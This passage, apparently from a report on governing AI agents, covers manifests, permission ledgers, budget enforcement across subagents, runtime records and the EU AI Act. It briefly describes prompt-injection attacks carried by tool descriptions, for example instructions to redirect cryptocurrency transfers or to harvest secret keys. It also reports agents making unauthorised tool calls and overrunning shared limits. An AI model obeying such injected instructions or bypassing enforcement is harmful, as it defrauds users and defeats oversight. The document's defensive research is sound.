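The memory hash can confirm that the maker delivered the assistant with an empty memory, or with the same starting notes that the maker tested. It identifies only the memory on the first day. By 1 December the building firm's assistant has 140 notes and the dental clinics' has six, but both bills of materials still contain the same hash of an empty file.

Hashing the memory every night would show that it had changed, but not whether the change mattered. These hashes would mainly be useful to someone who has a copy of the notes and wants to confirm that the copy is complete and unaltered.

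### What the code shows before a run

Software can fill in part of a bill of materials by reading the agent's code, which avoids relying on the maker's account. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this without running the agent. The tool finds where a program defines its agents, prompts, models, tools and memory, and works out how they connect.

In their example, one agent searches the web and can hand work to another that sends email. The two share a stored session, and a person must approve every email. A plain list of parts would show only a search tool and an email tool. Recording the connections as well would show that text from a website could end up in an email, and that a person would have to approve it first.

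The tool analysed 98 of 100 sampled programs and found 2,295 components and 1,008 links between them. A comparable tool from Cisco found 22 links in the same sample, nearly all between agents and models. Wang and colleagues also searched 5,399 programs for paths that let prompt text influence a sensitive tool, and found them in 238. When they checked 100 of the reports by hand, 73 were correct. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but the tool at the end was less dangerous than the software had classified it.

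They also checked 100 unflagged agents with access to powerful tools and found nine risks that the software had missed. Some of these agents attached their tools while running, which made the connection hard to find in the code. Outside tool servers cause the same difficulty, because the agent's code contains the server's address but not its list of tools.

The method covers Python programs written with five common frameworks. It excludes finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, and it reports what a program could do, not what the model will do. A maker could run it before each release to check the manifest against the code, but would need another check for tools that change afterwards.

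### From written rules to enforcement

Each rule in one of Mavračić's policy cards names the actor, the action, its target, a condition and an effect. For example, a rule might send any payment above $500 to the clerk. An exception needs an approver, a reason and an expiry time. The finance manager could raise the limit to $2,000 for three days at the end of the year, and the exception would then end automatically.

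The rules fill one of the card's ten sections. Others cover the card's scope, logging, performance thresholds, duties such as notifying someone, and how the card may change. A validator rejects a card that expires before it takes effect, or that sets a log retention period shorter than the interval between reviews. These checks catch careless drafting, but a card can pass all of them even if the agent ignores it.

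Mavračić describes the card as both guidance for the agent and input for enforcement software. These two uses give very different protection. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a test of agents with MCP tools in which the rate of unauthorised calls was 48.5% to 68.5% when only instructions in the prompt restricted tool use. Listing the allowed tools in the prompt reduced the rate to 4.0% to 37.0%. When a separate program removed the forbidden tools before the model could see them, the rate was zero. This is expected, since the agent no longer had those tools to call, and it is the reason to enforce limits outside the model.

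Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, built a system that enforces manifests for MCP servers, modelled on the permissions of Android phone apps. It works as follows:

1. The server comes with a manifest that lists general capabilities, such as reading files or connecting to the network.
2. The user turns these into specific permissions, such as one folder or one web address.
3. The system starts the server in a container, an isolated environment that blocks access to everything else.
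4. The agent can call the server's tools as usual, but the tools can reach only what the user approved. If the agent asks for a kind of access missing from the manifest, the system stops the run.

Few servers have such manifests, so the researchers had language models write them from the code of 296 popular servers. They sent 96 to the servers' developers and reported that 80.9% were accurate. However, 74% of the developers never replied, and the published percentages imply that only 21 manifests received verdicts, of which 17 were acceptances. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the generated manifests with ones that two of the researchers wrote by hand. The two versions were identical for 28 of 48 servers, and most of the errors in the others were missing capabilities. If the manifests were enforced, a missing capability would block some of the server's functions, which users would probably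 notice sooner than an unnecessary permission.

The system blocked nine attacks in tests on malicious and vulnerable servers. In one, a fake Google Maps server secretly switched to another internet address. The switch failed because the container allowed connections only to Google's address. The system added little delay. Common operations took 0.6 milliseconds longer on average on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine, and starting a server took up to about 0.4 seconds longer.

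The container did not block attacks that used only what the manifest allowed. In one, a server that tells the time had a description instructing the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a different account. The manifest allowed the transfer tool to make transfers, so the container did not stop it. The invoice assistant is similarly vulnerable if a fraudster changes a supplier's bank details. A container could restrict the payment tool to the bank's address, but it couldn't distinguish a correct payment from a fraudulent one, or $400 from $40,000. Enforcing the $500 limit requires a program that reads the amount in each payment call.

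### Whether a ceiling survives change

If software enforces a manifest, the assistant can do only what its effective authority and the manifest both allow:

F<sub>t</sub> = E<sub>t</sub> ∩ K

The assistant's effective authority can grow or shrink every day, but the part that remains after applying the manifest never goes beyond the fixed set of actions the manifest allows.

A harness that enforced the manifest would have prevented the drift in the accounts department. The manifest only allows the assistant to read the accounts mailbox, so the harness would have refused the first deletion in October and access to the managing director's email in November.

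Bühler and colleagues tested a weather tool that behaved normally at first, then altered its own description to include instructions for the agent to read a system file and collect secret keys. The container blocked access to the file. The manifest remained effective because it limited file access regardless of the tool's description.

A ceiling can still fail if an action doesn't go through the program that enforces it. The mailbox server runs on another company's computers, so a container in the accounts department can't restrict what happens there. If the server's operator changed "read" to also forward a copy of each message, a harness that checked only the operation's name would still allow the call. A subagent with its own connection to a tool server could also bypass a check that covered only the main agent.

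Someone can also raise the ceiling, as the building firm did when it increased its payment limit to $5,000. The old manifest is then out of date like any other document. But the enforcing program has to read the new limit from a file to apply it, and reviewers can compare that file with the old one.

### Ten subagents with $500 each

A limit can hold for every agent separately and fail for the group. Suppose the firm decides that an agent may spend no more than $500 a day without approval, and the assistant starts ten subagents that can make payments. Each gets a copy of the limit and keeps track of its own spending. If each spends $500, the total is

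10 × $500 = $5,000

and no subagent has broken its rule. The subagents also satisfy the manifest's requirement that they have no more permission than the assistant. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) includes a condition of this kind, that a child's budget must not exceed its parent's. Ten children with $500 each all meet it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds the missing requirement, which is that the budgets of children running at the same time must not add up to more than the parent has left.

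*AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority between agents, attaches a spending limit to each access token. The limit doesn't fall as the holder spends, so the program that runs the agents has to keep track of the total.

Heng (2026) proves in *Global Coherence* that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. One repair is a ledger that every payment has to go through. Suppose it starts the day with $500. One subagent pays $312, which leaves $188, and another pays $150, which leaves $38. When a third asks to pay $90, the ledger refuses or sends the request to the clerk. The ledger has to check the balance and deduct the payment in a single step. Otherwise two subagents could both see a balance of $188 and each pay $150, bringing the day's spending to $612.

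The other fix is to divide the money in advance. With $50 each, ten subagents can't exceed $500 even if they never communicate, but none of them could pay the $312 invoice. The ledger is better when invoices vary widely in size.

*Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, subtracts any budget given to a subagent from its parent's budget. Small mistakes in the code can undo this protection. An early version let a parent increase its own budget by giving a subagent a negative amount. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, uses a programming language that prevents code from copying a budget or spending it twice. Any code that can call the function that creates budgets can still make a new one, so developers have to restrict access to that function too.

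Heng also tested whether agents stay within a shared limit when they can see how much is left. A planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 command runs. In ordinary conditions, the team exceeded the limit in all five trials, using about three times its allowance. When the agents could see the current count, they still exceeded the limit in four of five trials. When the harness kept the count and refused the 21st run, every trial stopped at 20, and average progress on the task did not fall. Five trials per condition is a small sample, but the results suggest that a shared limit in the assistant's instructions would be a poor substitute for a ledger. The manifest should therefore set one limit for the assistant and all its subagents together, and name the program that keeps the total.

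### Wide ceilings and narrow grants

The main objection to manifests, as with the $10,000 payment ceiling, is that readers learn little from a limit wide enough for every need. The manifests that Bühler and colleagues generated give this some support. Of the 296 servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files, so a manifest with those two lines would fit a large share of them. The user's choice of folder and web address is more informative, but the general manifest that comes with the server doesn't include it.

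Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how far an agent's permission ceiling can exceed what its tasks need. The study used an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, weighted by risk. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted risk, compared with giving every agent all 15. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

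These per-task grants are a good reply to the objection, but in 23 of 100 test tasks the combined system withheld at least one permission the task required. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should do this in fewer than 10% of tasks, and no version of the small model met that standard. Claude Haiku 4.5, in the same role, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but gave unnecessary ones more often. The 84.4% figure counts every permission removed, including those the agent needed.

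A grant can therefore look safe because it stops the agent from working. *Ajar* (2026) counts both the unnecessary calls a defence allows and the necessary ones. In its tests of five defences, two that left almost the same amount of excess access differed by 37 percentage points in the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The amount of excess access also varied between runs on identical input. A maker who publishes figures for per-task grants should include both measures and repeat the tests.

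Per-task grants can control more than the choice of tool. In *ToolFence* (2026), a separate model writes the limits from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. The limits cover how many times the agent may call a tool and where each important value must come from. For an invoice, the grant could require the supplier's account number to come from the ledger, so the agent could not use one from a fraudulent email. This rule wouldn't help if the fraudster had already got the ledger changed.

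*AGENTCAP* (2026) makes the grant even shorter-lived. The agent proposes a tool call and states its purpose, and a policy program checks conditions such as whether the tool allows that purpose and whether sensitive values came from an acceptable source. If the call passes, the agent gets a signed token that soon expires, and a gateway checks that the token is valid before forwarding the call. The model supplies the stated purpose, so the system doesn't treat it as proof of good intentions.

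The wide ceiling still limits the damage when a narrow grant goes wrong. As Noyan points out, an attacker who can alter the task description can make the classifier grant too much. The department's ceiling doesn't depend on that description. Makers can also narrow the ceiling itself. *SkillScope* (2026) finds and removes privileges that an agent's skills don't need, using an average of about 47,000 tokens per skill. A marketplace would have to do this only once for each version.

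For the invoice assistant, the manifest might allow any payment up to $500 until the end of December, while a grant at ten o'clock on Tuesday allows one payment of $312 to the timber merchant. An auditor can learn much more from the grant about what the assistant could do at that moment. But the grant didn't exist when the maker wrote the manifest, and it expires within minutes, so the auditor can find it later only if some program recorded it.

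## Live permission tracking and runtime records

Live permission tracking means keeping a current, queryable record of which permissions each agent holds, who granted them and when they expire. With such a record, an auditor could look up the invoice assistant's $312 grant after it expired.

### Replaying the events

The simplest design is a log that software adds to but never edits. The log records each grant, approval, expiry, revocation and subagent start as a timestamped event. To find the permissions at time t, a program starts with an empty record and applies every event up to t in order. Anyone with the full list of a bank account's deposits and withdrawals can calculate its balance on any past day in the same way.

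Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, call such a log an authorization ledger. In the ledger they built for their tests, each grant has a parent, which is the earlier grant it depends on. Only grants from the owner of the resource have no parent. A grant g is effective at time t if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its period has begun and has not ended: start(g) ≤ t < end(g).
- Nobody has revoked it by time t.
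- Its parent is also effective at time t.

An agent can pass on a permission only if its own grant allows this and lasts at least as long as the new one. Under cascading revocation, revoking a grant also ends every grant that depends on it. The alternative rule, called persistent, keeps the dependent grants on file, and they can become active again if someone restores the parent. A firm has to choose between these rules because they give different results when a manager revokes a permission at 10:40 and restores it at 10:50.

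Suppose the accounts department keeps a ledger with cascading revocation. The table shows an invented morning, Tuesday 1 December. Its last two columns describe a subagent that deals with the timber merchant.

| Time | Event | Allowed by the ledger | Possible in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:55 | An administrator lets the assistant read the mailbox and pass this permission on | — | — |
| 9:00 | The finance manager lets the assistant pay invoices of up to $500, or more with the clerk's approval, and pass this on, until 17:00 | — | — |
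| 10:30 | The assistant starts the subagent | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10:31 | The assistant lets the subagent read the mailbox until 10:41 and pay the merchant until 11:00 | Read the mailbox; pay up to $500 | The same |
| 10:36 | The clerk approves one invoice for $740 | Also pay the $740 invoice | The same |
| 10:40 | The finance manager hears of a fraud and revokes the 9:00 grant | Read the mailbox | Read the mailbox; pay up to $500; pay the $740 invoice |
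| 10:41 | The mailbox permission expires | Nothing | Pay up to $500; pay the $740 invoice |
| 10:42 | The subagent pays an invoice for $312 | Nothing | Pay up to $500; pay the $740 invoice |
| 10:44 | The revocation reaches the program that checks the subagent's payments | Nothing | Nothing |

The revocation arrives late because that program downloads the list of revocations only every five minutes. A new grant takes effect at once because the subagent presents its grant with each payment.

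### What the subagent could do at 10:42, and who allowed it

The finance manager allowed payments to the timber merchant at 9:00, and the assistant passed this permission to the subagent at 10:31. The clerk approved a larger invoice, for $740, at 10:36. The finance manager withdrew the permission at 10:40. At 10:42 the subagent could no longer read the mailbox, but it could still pay the merchant up to $500 per invoice, as well as the approved $740 invoice, even though the firm no longer allowed these payments.

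This answer requires both when the finance manager issued the revocation and when it took effect. If the payment program never reported receiving the revocation at 10:44, a replay would show a subagent with no permissions making a payment, and an investigator might suspect a stolen credential. *GUARDTs* (2026), a design for controlling access to data copied across several computers, treats such differences as normal. Each copy has its own view of the grants and revocations, and the views agree only once every event has reached every copy.

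Clock errors can also make events appear in the wrong order. If the payment program's clock ran three minutes slow, it would date the payment 10:39, before the revocation. The program should therefore record which grant it relied on as well as the time. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) attaches the whole chain of grants to each request, which in this example runs from the finance manager to the assistant to the subagent. If an agent holds permissions through several chains, the system doesn't combine them to give it more power. An incident that affects an agent outside the chain doesn't automatically count against the request.

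A ledger also has to record each grant, because a list of current permissions is not enough to predict what a revocation will do. Suppose the head of purchasing had separately let the subagent pay the merchant at 10:33. At 10:39, the list of permissions would be the same with or without this extra grant. After 10:40, the subagent could legitimately keep paying only if the extra grant existed.

Choi and colleagues prove that the number of such hidden differences grows quickly. Take one permission, with an owner and N other people or agents who can pass it on. There are at least

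2<sup>N(N−1)/2</sup>

histories that agree on who can currently reach whom through chains of grants, but that some later revocation would tell apart. For the assistant and ten subagents, N is 11 and the number is 2<sup>55</sup>, or about 36 quadrillion. Storage is not the obstacle, since 55 bits are enough to distinguish them all, about as much as seven letters of text. The firm only has to avoid throwing the information away.

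### Why the model should not keep the ledger

The assistant could in principle keep track of permissions in its own notes. Choi and colleagues tested this with pairs of invented cases. Both cases in a pair ended with the same revocation and question, but earlier events made the correct answers different. A model passed only if it answered both correctly.

In one test, two open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, updated a short memory as events arrived. Using that memory, Qwen got 57 of 96 pairs right and Gemma got 61. When given an exact ledger that fit in the same space, they got 94 and 88. Some of the memories had lost a grant that another grant depended on. In other cases, the memory passed the researchers' checks but the model still answered incorrectly.

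The paper also compares a program that only advised on permissions with one that enforced them. In each of two sets of 128 runs, a Qwen model tried eight unauthorised actions. The advisory program let all eight go ahead, while the enforcing program blocked them all. The cases were artificial and covered few models, and stronger models may keep better notes. But the enforcing program worked without any improvement in the model's judgment, so a firm doesn't need to wait for a model that can remember its own permissions.

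### Traces, permission records and inventories

Companies keep several kinds of runtime record, and vendors often call them all "visibility". A trace records what happened, step by step. A permission record lists what each agent was allowed to do and who allowed it. An inventory lists the agents, tools and other components that exist.

| Record | Entry for the subagent at 10:42 | Question it leaves open |
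|---|---|---|
| Trace | Paid invoice for $312 | Did anyone allow this? |
| Permission record | Payment grant from the assistant; parent revoked at 10:40 | Did it pay anything? |
| Inventory | Subagent for the timber merchant, started by the invoice assistant | What may it do, and what has it done? |

The trace has no entry for the $740 invoice because the subagent never tried to pay it. An auditor who wanted to know how much the firm could have lost would need the permission record. The auditor couldn't use that record to confirm that the merchant received $312, though, because the bank might have rejected the payment. If an agent appears in neither the trace nor the permission record, it may have done nothing, or nobody may have connected it to the logs. The auditor would need the inventory to know that the agent exists before investigating which happened.

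Of the various runtime records, developers have worked longest on traces. Many use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI set common names for steps such as starting an agent or running a tool, and common fields for the agent's identity and the tool's name. This lets one program read traces from different companies' harnesses. As of 2025 the conventions were still in development. Recording prompts and replies, which may be sensitive, was optional, and there was no standard field for the person who had authorised an action. A firm could add its own field, but other companies' software would not be able to interpret it.

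*The Agent Runtime Has to Become Inspectable* (Zinner, 2026) gives the example of an engineer whose trace contains every step of a successful job. When a customer's compliance office asks who approved one of the actions, she can't tell them.

Unlike a trace, the audit log in *Faramesh* (2026) records only authorization decisions, not their effects. Each entry ties a decision to the exact action and the circumstances in which the system made it. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. For the payment at 10:42, such a log would show that the program accepted the grant using an outdated list of revocations, provided the recorded circumstances included the list's version.

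### Agentao

Agentao, an open-source harness, combines a permission record with a trace. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, who work at institutions under China's Ministry of Public Security, describe how it handles each tool call:

1. The model proposes a call, and the harness gives it an identifier that stays the same throughout.
2. The harness decides whether to allow the call, refuse it or ask for confirmation. It first refuses anything on a fixed list of unsafe actions. After that it applies the limits for this particular run, then the rules of the application that contains the agent, then the current permission mode, and finally the tool's own default.
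3. It records the decision before anything runs.
4. If the call goes ahead, the harness records its start and its end. A refused or cancelled call gets a decision and a final outcome, so it can't be mistaken for a successful one.

It matters which rule takes precedence, because a run can have a restriction that a broader permission can't override. If the finance manager forbade payments for one run, a general rule allowing payments of up to $500 would not permit them in that run.

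Subagents go through the same checks whenever they use a tool. The harness also records which session started each subagent, whether the subagent finished, failed or was cancelled, and what happened to its result. An investigator could therefore trace the $312 payment to the assistant's session.

Agentao separates memories by user and by project, so a note from one client's project need not appear in another's. When the agent searches its memory, the harness ranks entries by visible factors such as tags, matching words and age, so a developer can work out why a particular note came up. However, the ranking doesn't record who vouched for a note, and a false note with the right tags could still come first.

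One of the paper's examples shows how a complete record can document a weak check. An agent drafts replies to customers, and a rule lets it send a reply automatically if its confidence is at least 0.9. The model supplies the confidence figure with the call, so if it supplied an incorrect value of 0.95, the harness would allow the reply and log the decision correctly. The approval field in the invoice assistant's payment tool could have the same weakness.

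Jin and colleagues present three case studies and no measurements. They didn't test how accurately the harness enforces permissions or how much it slows an agent down. The design is a useful concrete example of what to record, but a firm would have to measure the overhead itself.

### Inventories that update themselves

A bill of materials compiled at release misses components that a program loads later. In *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026) built a system that updates the inventory while the program runs. It takes one snapshot when the program's container starts, another after the program has found the packages it needs, and a last one just before the program writes its output. Between snapshots, a monitor watches for newly loaded software. The system compares the snapshots and merges them into one record.

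The system used about 4% of the processor's capacity and less than 300 megabytes of memory. When the researchers used its records to repeat old jobs, the results matched within a small numerical tolerance 98.6% of the time and were identical byte for byte 96.4% of the time. ReproZip, an older tool that packages a program with its files, used about 12% of the processor's capacity and produced identical results 72.1% of the time. The comparison is rough because ReproZip had a different purpose.

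These figures come from data-analysis jobs in R and Python, not from language-model agents. The "agents" in the paper's title are programs that follow fixed rules. A language-model agent would probably be harder to track, because a tool server on another company's computers can change without loading anything on the firm's machine. An inventory that relied only on snapshots would also miss a subagent that ran for forty seconds between two of them.

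Radanliev and colleagues did plan for failures of the monitor itself. If it stops unexpectedly or returns a damaged record, the system holds back the job's output. If more than 2% of the expected components are missing or have the wrong hash, a person must review the case. The accounts department could apply a similar rule and stop the assistant from paying anyone while its ledger is offline.

### Agent directories in late 2026

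Large companies can now buy some of these records as a service. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for managing agents, since it launched in May. Customers can connect agents that run on other companies' platforms, including Amazon's, Google's and Salesforce's. For each connected agent, an administrator can see its owner, its tools and where it was created. On some platforms, the administrator can also see what the agent did and which models and tools it called.

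According to Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence*, Agent 365 holds the full list of agents, while Entra, the company's identity service, manages their identities and permissions. An agent without an Entra identity appears only in Agent 365. An auditor who checked only Entra would miss that agent, and one who found it in Agent 365 would have to get its permissions from somewhere else.

The gap should narrow as more agents get identities. In November 2026, Microsoft began automatically giving Entra identities to connected agents from Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and several others. It expected to finish the rollout in December. An administrator can then revoke one agent's access without locking out the employee who uses it.

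The registry can be out of date. In a preview version that Microsoft documented in June, an administrator clicked a button to copy agents from another platform into the registry, and the page showed the date of the last copy. Scheduled updates were planned for later. A new agent created on Amazon's platform would not appear in the registry until someone next clicked the button.

Connecting the registry to other platforms also creates new permissions for the firm to track. The June instructions called for an Amazon key that could run and delete agents as well as list them. In November Microsoft previewed a way to connect some platforms without storing a key that an attacker could steal.

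The directories cover only the agents their makers support. Microsoft counts agents on its overview page only if they come from supported or connected platforms. Microsoft's *Agent 365 integration* notes that even on Foundry, the company's own platform for building agents, some types of agent don't support every registration and activity collection feature. Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs* (2026) lists four points where Foundry can check an agent's work: the user's request, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output.

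All of this comes from the vendor's own description. The 50 million figure is good evidence that customers use the registry, but it doesn't measure coverage, because nobody knows how many agents are unregistered. It also doesn't show how often the listed owner, tools and permissions are correct.

### Where live records fall short

Employees can install agents on their laptops without telling anyone. Microsoft warns that such agents can read files and run code without using any cloud service that their employer manages. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced that its security software would look for these agents, starting with OpenClaw on Windows devices. It planned to add others, such as Claude Code. A firm that saw no unregistered agents on its dashboard in May might still have had employees running agents that the software did not yet detect.

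A registered agent can also take actions that the harness doesn't record. Suppose the assistant has permission to run a small program, and the program sends ten emails. The harness records only one tool call. The mail system may have a record of the ten emails, but an investigator has to know to look there. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their harness can't control what an outside service does after it receives an authorised request. The best remedy is to keep records at both ends and compare them, so that someone looks into any email in the mail system's log that has no matching entry from the harness.

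If a subagent made a $500 payment every forty seconds, it could pay out $3,000 during the four-minute delay between 10:40 and 10:44. The firm could shorten the delay by having the payment program check the ledger before every payment. *Provable Compliance* (2026) proposes a similar check of whether a grant is still valid at the moment someone relies on it. But when the ledger is unavailable, the firm has to choose between stopping its payments and relying on permissions that may be out of date. Stopping is usually safer for supplier payments, since most invoices can wait an hour.

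The records also grow quickly. Agentao's rules produce at least three events for every tool call that runs. A busy session could run 1,800 subagents in an hour, and if each made ten calls, the log would gain at least 54,000 events. Storing them is cheap, but nobody will read them all, so an investigator needs software that can search by agent, grant and time. The firm also has to decide how long to keep them, unless a law sets the period.

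A permission ledger may be sensitive even without the agent's notes or emails. A fraudster could use one from the accounts department to learn who can approve large payments, which suppliers the firm uses and how long a revocation takes to arrive. Jin and colleagues advise treating replay logs and memory stores as sensitive data, and the same applies to a ledger.

### What outsiders could see

Most live records are for the operator, the firm that runs the agent. The finance manager needs to know what the subagent can do at 10:42 to stop it. Someone deciding whether to buy the invoice assistant needs the card's account of what the product is for and how well it performed in tests. They have little use for another firm's events, which that firm has good reasons not to share. Suppliers, regulators and auditors may each need to check something about a running agent without seeing the whole ledger.

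A signed statement suits an outsider who deals with the agent directly. *Provable Compliance* describes a design in which the firm keeps its full record of who may do what and gives the outsider a statement with only the part that concerns them. The statement names the agent, the person who granted its authority, the purpose, the value limit, the period and the conditions for revocation. The firm's bank could receive one that covered payments to the timber merchant. If the bank checked the statement against the firm's record at 10:42, it would learn that the finance manager had withdrawn the permission and could refuse the $312 payment, even though the firm's payment program had let it through.

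An independent body could also vouch for the agent through the signed certificates in NANDA's AgentFacts. Wang, Raskar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* that outside organisations could also add reputation scores. An accountancy body might certify that a firm logs every payment its agents make. Such a certificate would be more useful to a supplier than a score for the model, but only as reliable as the body's inspections.

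The public is more likely to get a summary. Choi and colleagues found that a short summary can leave out what a reader needs. With the full history, GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right. With an automatic extract of at most 256 tokens, it got none, because the extracts for the two cases in each pair were identical. A firm that publishes a summary therefore has to decide first which questions readers should be able to answer from it. To show how well it controls its agents, it could publish the number of actions its software blocked each month, the longest time a revocation took to arrive, and the number of unregistered agents it found.

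An auditor needs access to the records. Microsoft's registry has a role called AI Reader that can view every agent but change none, and a firm could give an outside auditor that role for a few weeks. The auditor would still depend on the firm to keep honest records. A chain of hashes like Faramesh's reveals a change to one entry, but a firm that controls the whole log could rewrite the entry and recalculate every hash after it. If the firm sent the auditor the latest hash each night, the auditor could later detect such a rewrite, and would not need to see the log's contents until there was a reason to.

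## When a changed agent needs a new document

The accounts department could use a permission ledger and logs to list every change to the invoice assistant since 1 September, but somebody would still have to decide which changes made the September card unfit for use. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, argue that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. A regulator or a company therefore has to choose a test for when a changed model counts as new.

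### Five possible tests

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Retraining, or a replaced model | Changes to memory, tools, permissions and prompts |
| New version number | Releases that the maker has numbered | Notes, approvals and changes on a tool server |
| Measured change in behaviour | Any change that affects the test results | Effects in situations nobody tested |
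| Change in effective authority | New tools, wider tokens, saved approvals | Notes and prompts that change how the agent uses its authority |
| Change of purpose | A new use, even of the same software | Changes within the same use |

Regulators already use a version of the first test for models. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Prompts, notes and tools use no training compute, so an agent could accumulate any number of them without reaching that threshold.

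Version numbers are easy to check but give many false alarms, since most of the coding-agent releases Paixão and colleagues captured left the instructions and tools unchanged.

Measuring behaviour comes closer to what most readers want to know. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing the two models' abilities or their answers to individual questions, or estimating the difference more cheaply from facts such as how much data the developer used to retrain the model. They leave the threshold to policymakers. It can't be too low, because results vary by chance. Suppose the maker revises the assistant's prompt and tests it on 500 new invoices, and the score falls from 490 to 480. The standard error of the difference is

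√(2 × 0.97 × 0.03 / 500) ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points. Two equally good assistants would differ by 2 points or more about one time in sixteen, so the maker couldn't be sure that the new prompt was worse.

Software can detect a change in an agent's effective authority as soon as it happens, if it has access to data on all the tools, tokens and approvals. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* advises teams to review an agent's legal classification whenever they change its purpose, data access, tools or affected users. In its example, someone connects a document summariser to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. This changes both the agent's authority and its purpose, but a firm could change only the purpose by using the agent's existing access for something new.

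The tests work better together because each covers different lines of the card. A token that grants wider access makes the line on tools and permissions wrong but does not change the intended use. New weights cast doubt on the test score but not on the payment limit. The maker could therefore revise the affected lines and repeat the tests that depend on them, without starting again.

### What the EU AI Act requires

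The European Union's main law on AI is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act. Its most detailed documentation duties concern high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications or scores people's credit. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

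Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before putting the system on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, including the system's purpose and version, how it interacts with other software, its test results, and the relevant changes the provider makes over its lifetime. This documentation is for authorities and the bodies that assess systems. Deployers receive separate instructions for use.

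Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, partly to help identify situations that could lead to a "substantial modification". Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system's performance after sale. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It happens after the provider has put the system on the market or into service.
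- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.
- It affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or changes the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4). Smaller changes may still require the provider to update the documentation, but the Act doesn't specify which ones. In *AI Cards*, Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024) call substantial modification an obvious but incomplete answer to when a new document is needed, and note that the term itself is unclear. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) say developers seldom revise documentation voluntarily, even after major updates.

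Most of these duties are not yet in effect. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, logs and deployers' duties for high-risk systems (Articles 11, 12 and 26) | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
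| Reassessment and monitoring after sale (Articles 43 and 72) | In practice the same dates, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also postponed |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | Since 2 August 2025 |

EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August.

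High-risk systems already on the market when the new rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that sells an agent in 2027 could therefore become subject to the full rules only when it redesigns the agent in 2029. This spares companies from reassessing old products all at once, but it gives them a reason to put off improvements.

### Whether memory counts as planned learning

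Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act has an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, had them assessed and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which explains this rule, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

An agent's notes seem to fit that description, even though the weights stay the same. But the provider would have to state the limits of the change beforehand. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can bound in advance how much retraining will change a model's behaviour, and doubt one will appear soon. They were writing about changes to weights, but the experiments on memory give little reason to think the effects of notes are easier to predict.

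In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably can't currently meet the Act's requirements. Because this conclusion is limited to untraceable drift, a provider that logged every note, enforced limits on what notes could authorise and repeated its tests would have a better case, though no court has decided whether these measures are enough.

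Official guidance on agents is limited. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the existing definitions of AI systems and models cover agents, but calls its views on agents "only preliminary". According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems also cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. In those guidelines, published in May, the Commission announced separate guidance on who is responsible when someone modifies a system.

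*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, proposes what such guidance could contain. It lists added tools and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities" among the changes that could affect a system's risk, and it warns against treating routine updates as substantial modifications. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the project, would benefit from a narrow definition of that term. The warning is still reasonable, because a provider that had to repeat a full assessment after every small correction might stop making corrections.

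### Rules for the model underneath

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more specific rules on updates. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a report for the EU's AI Office on each model that could pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that their case for accepting those risks no longer holds. Reasons can include further training, access to additional tools, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. If a company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

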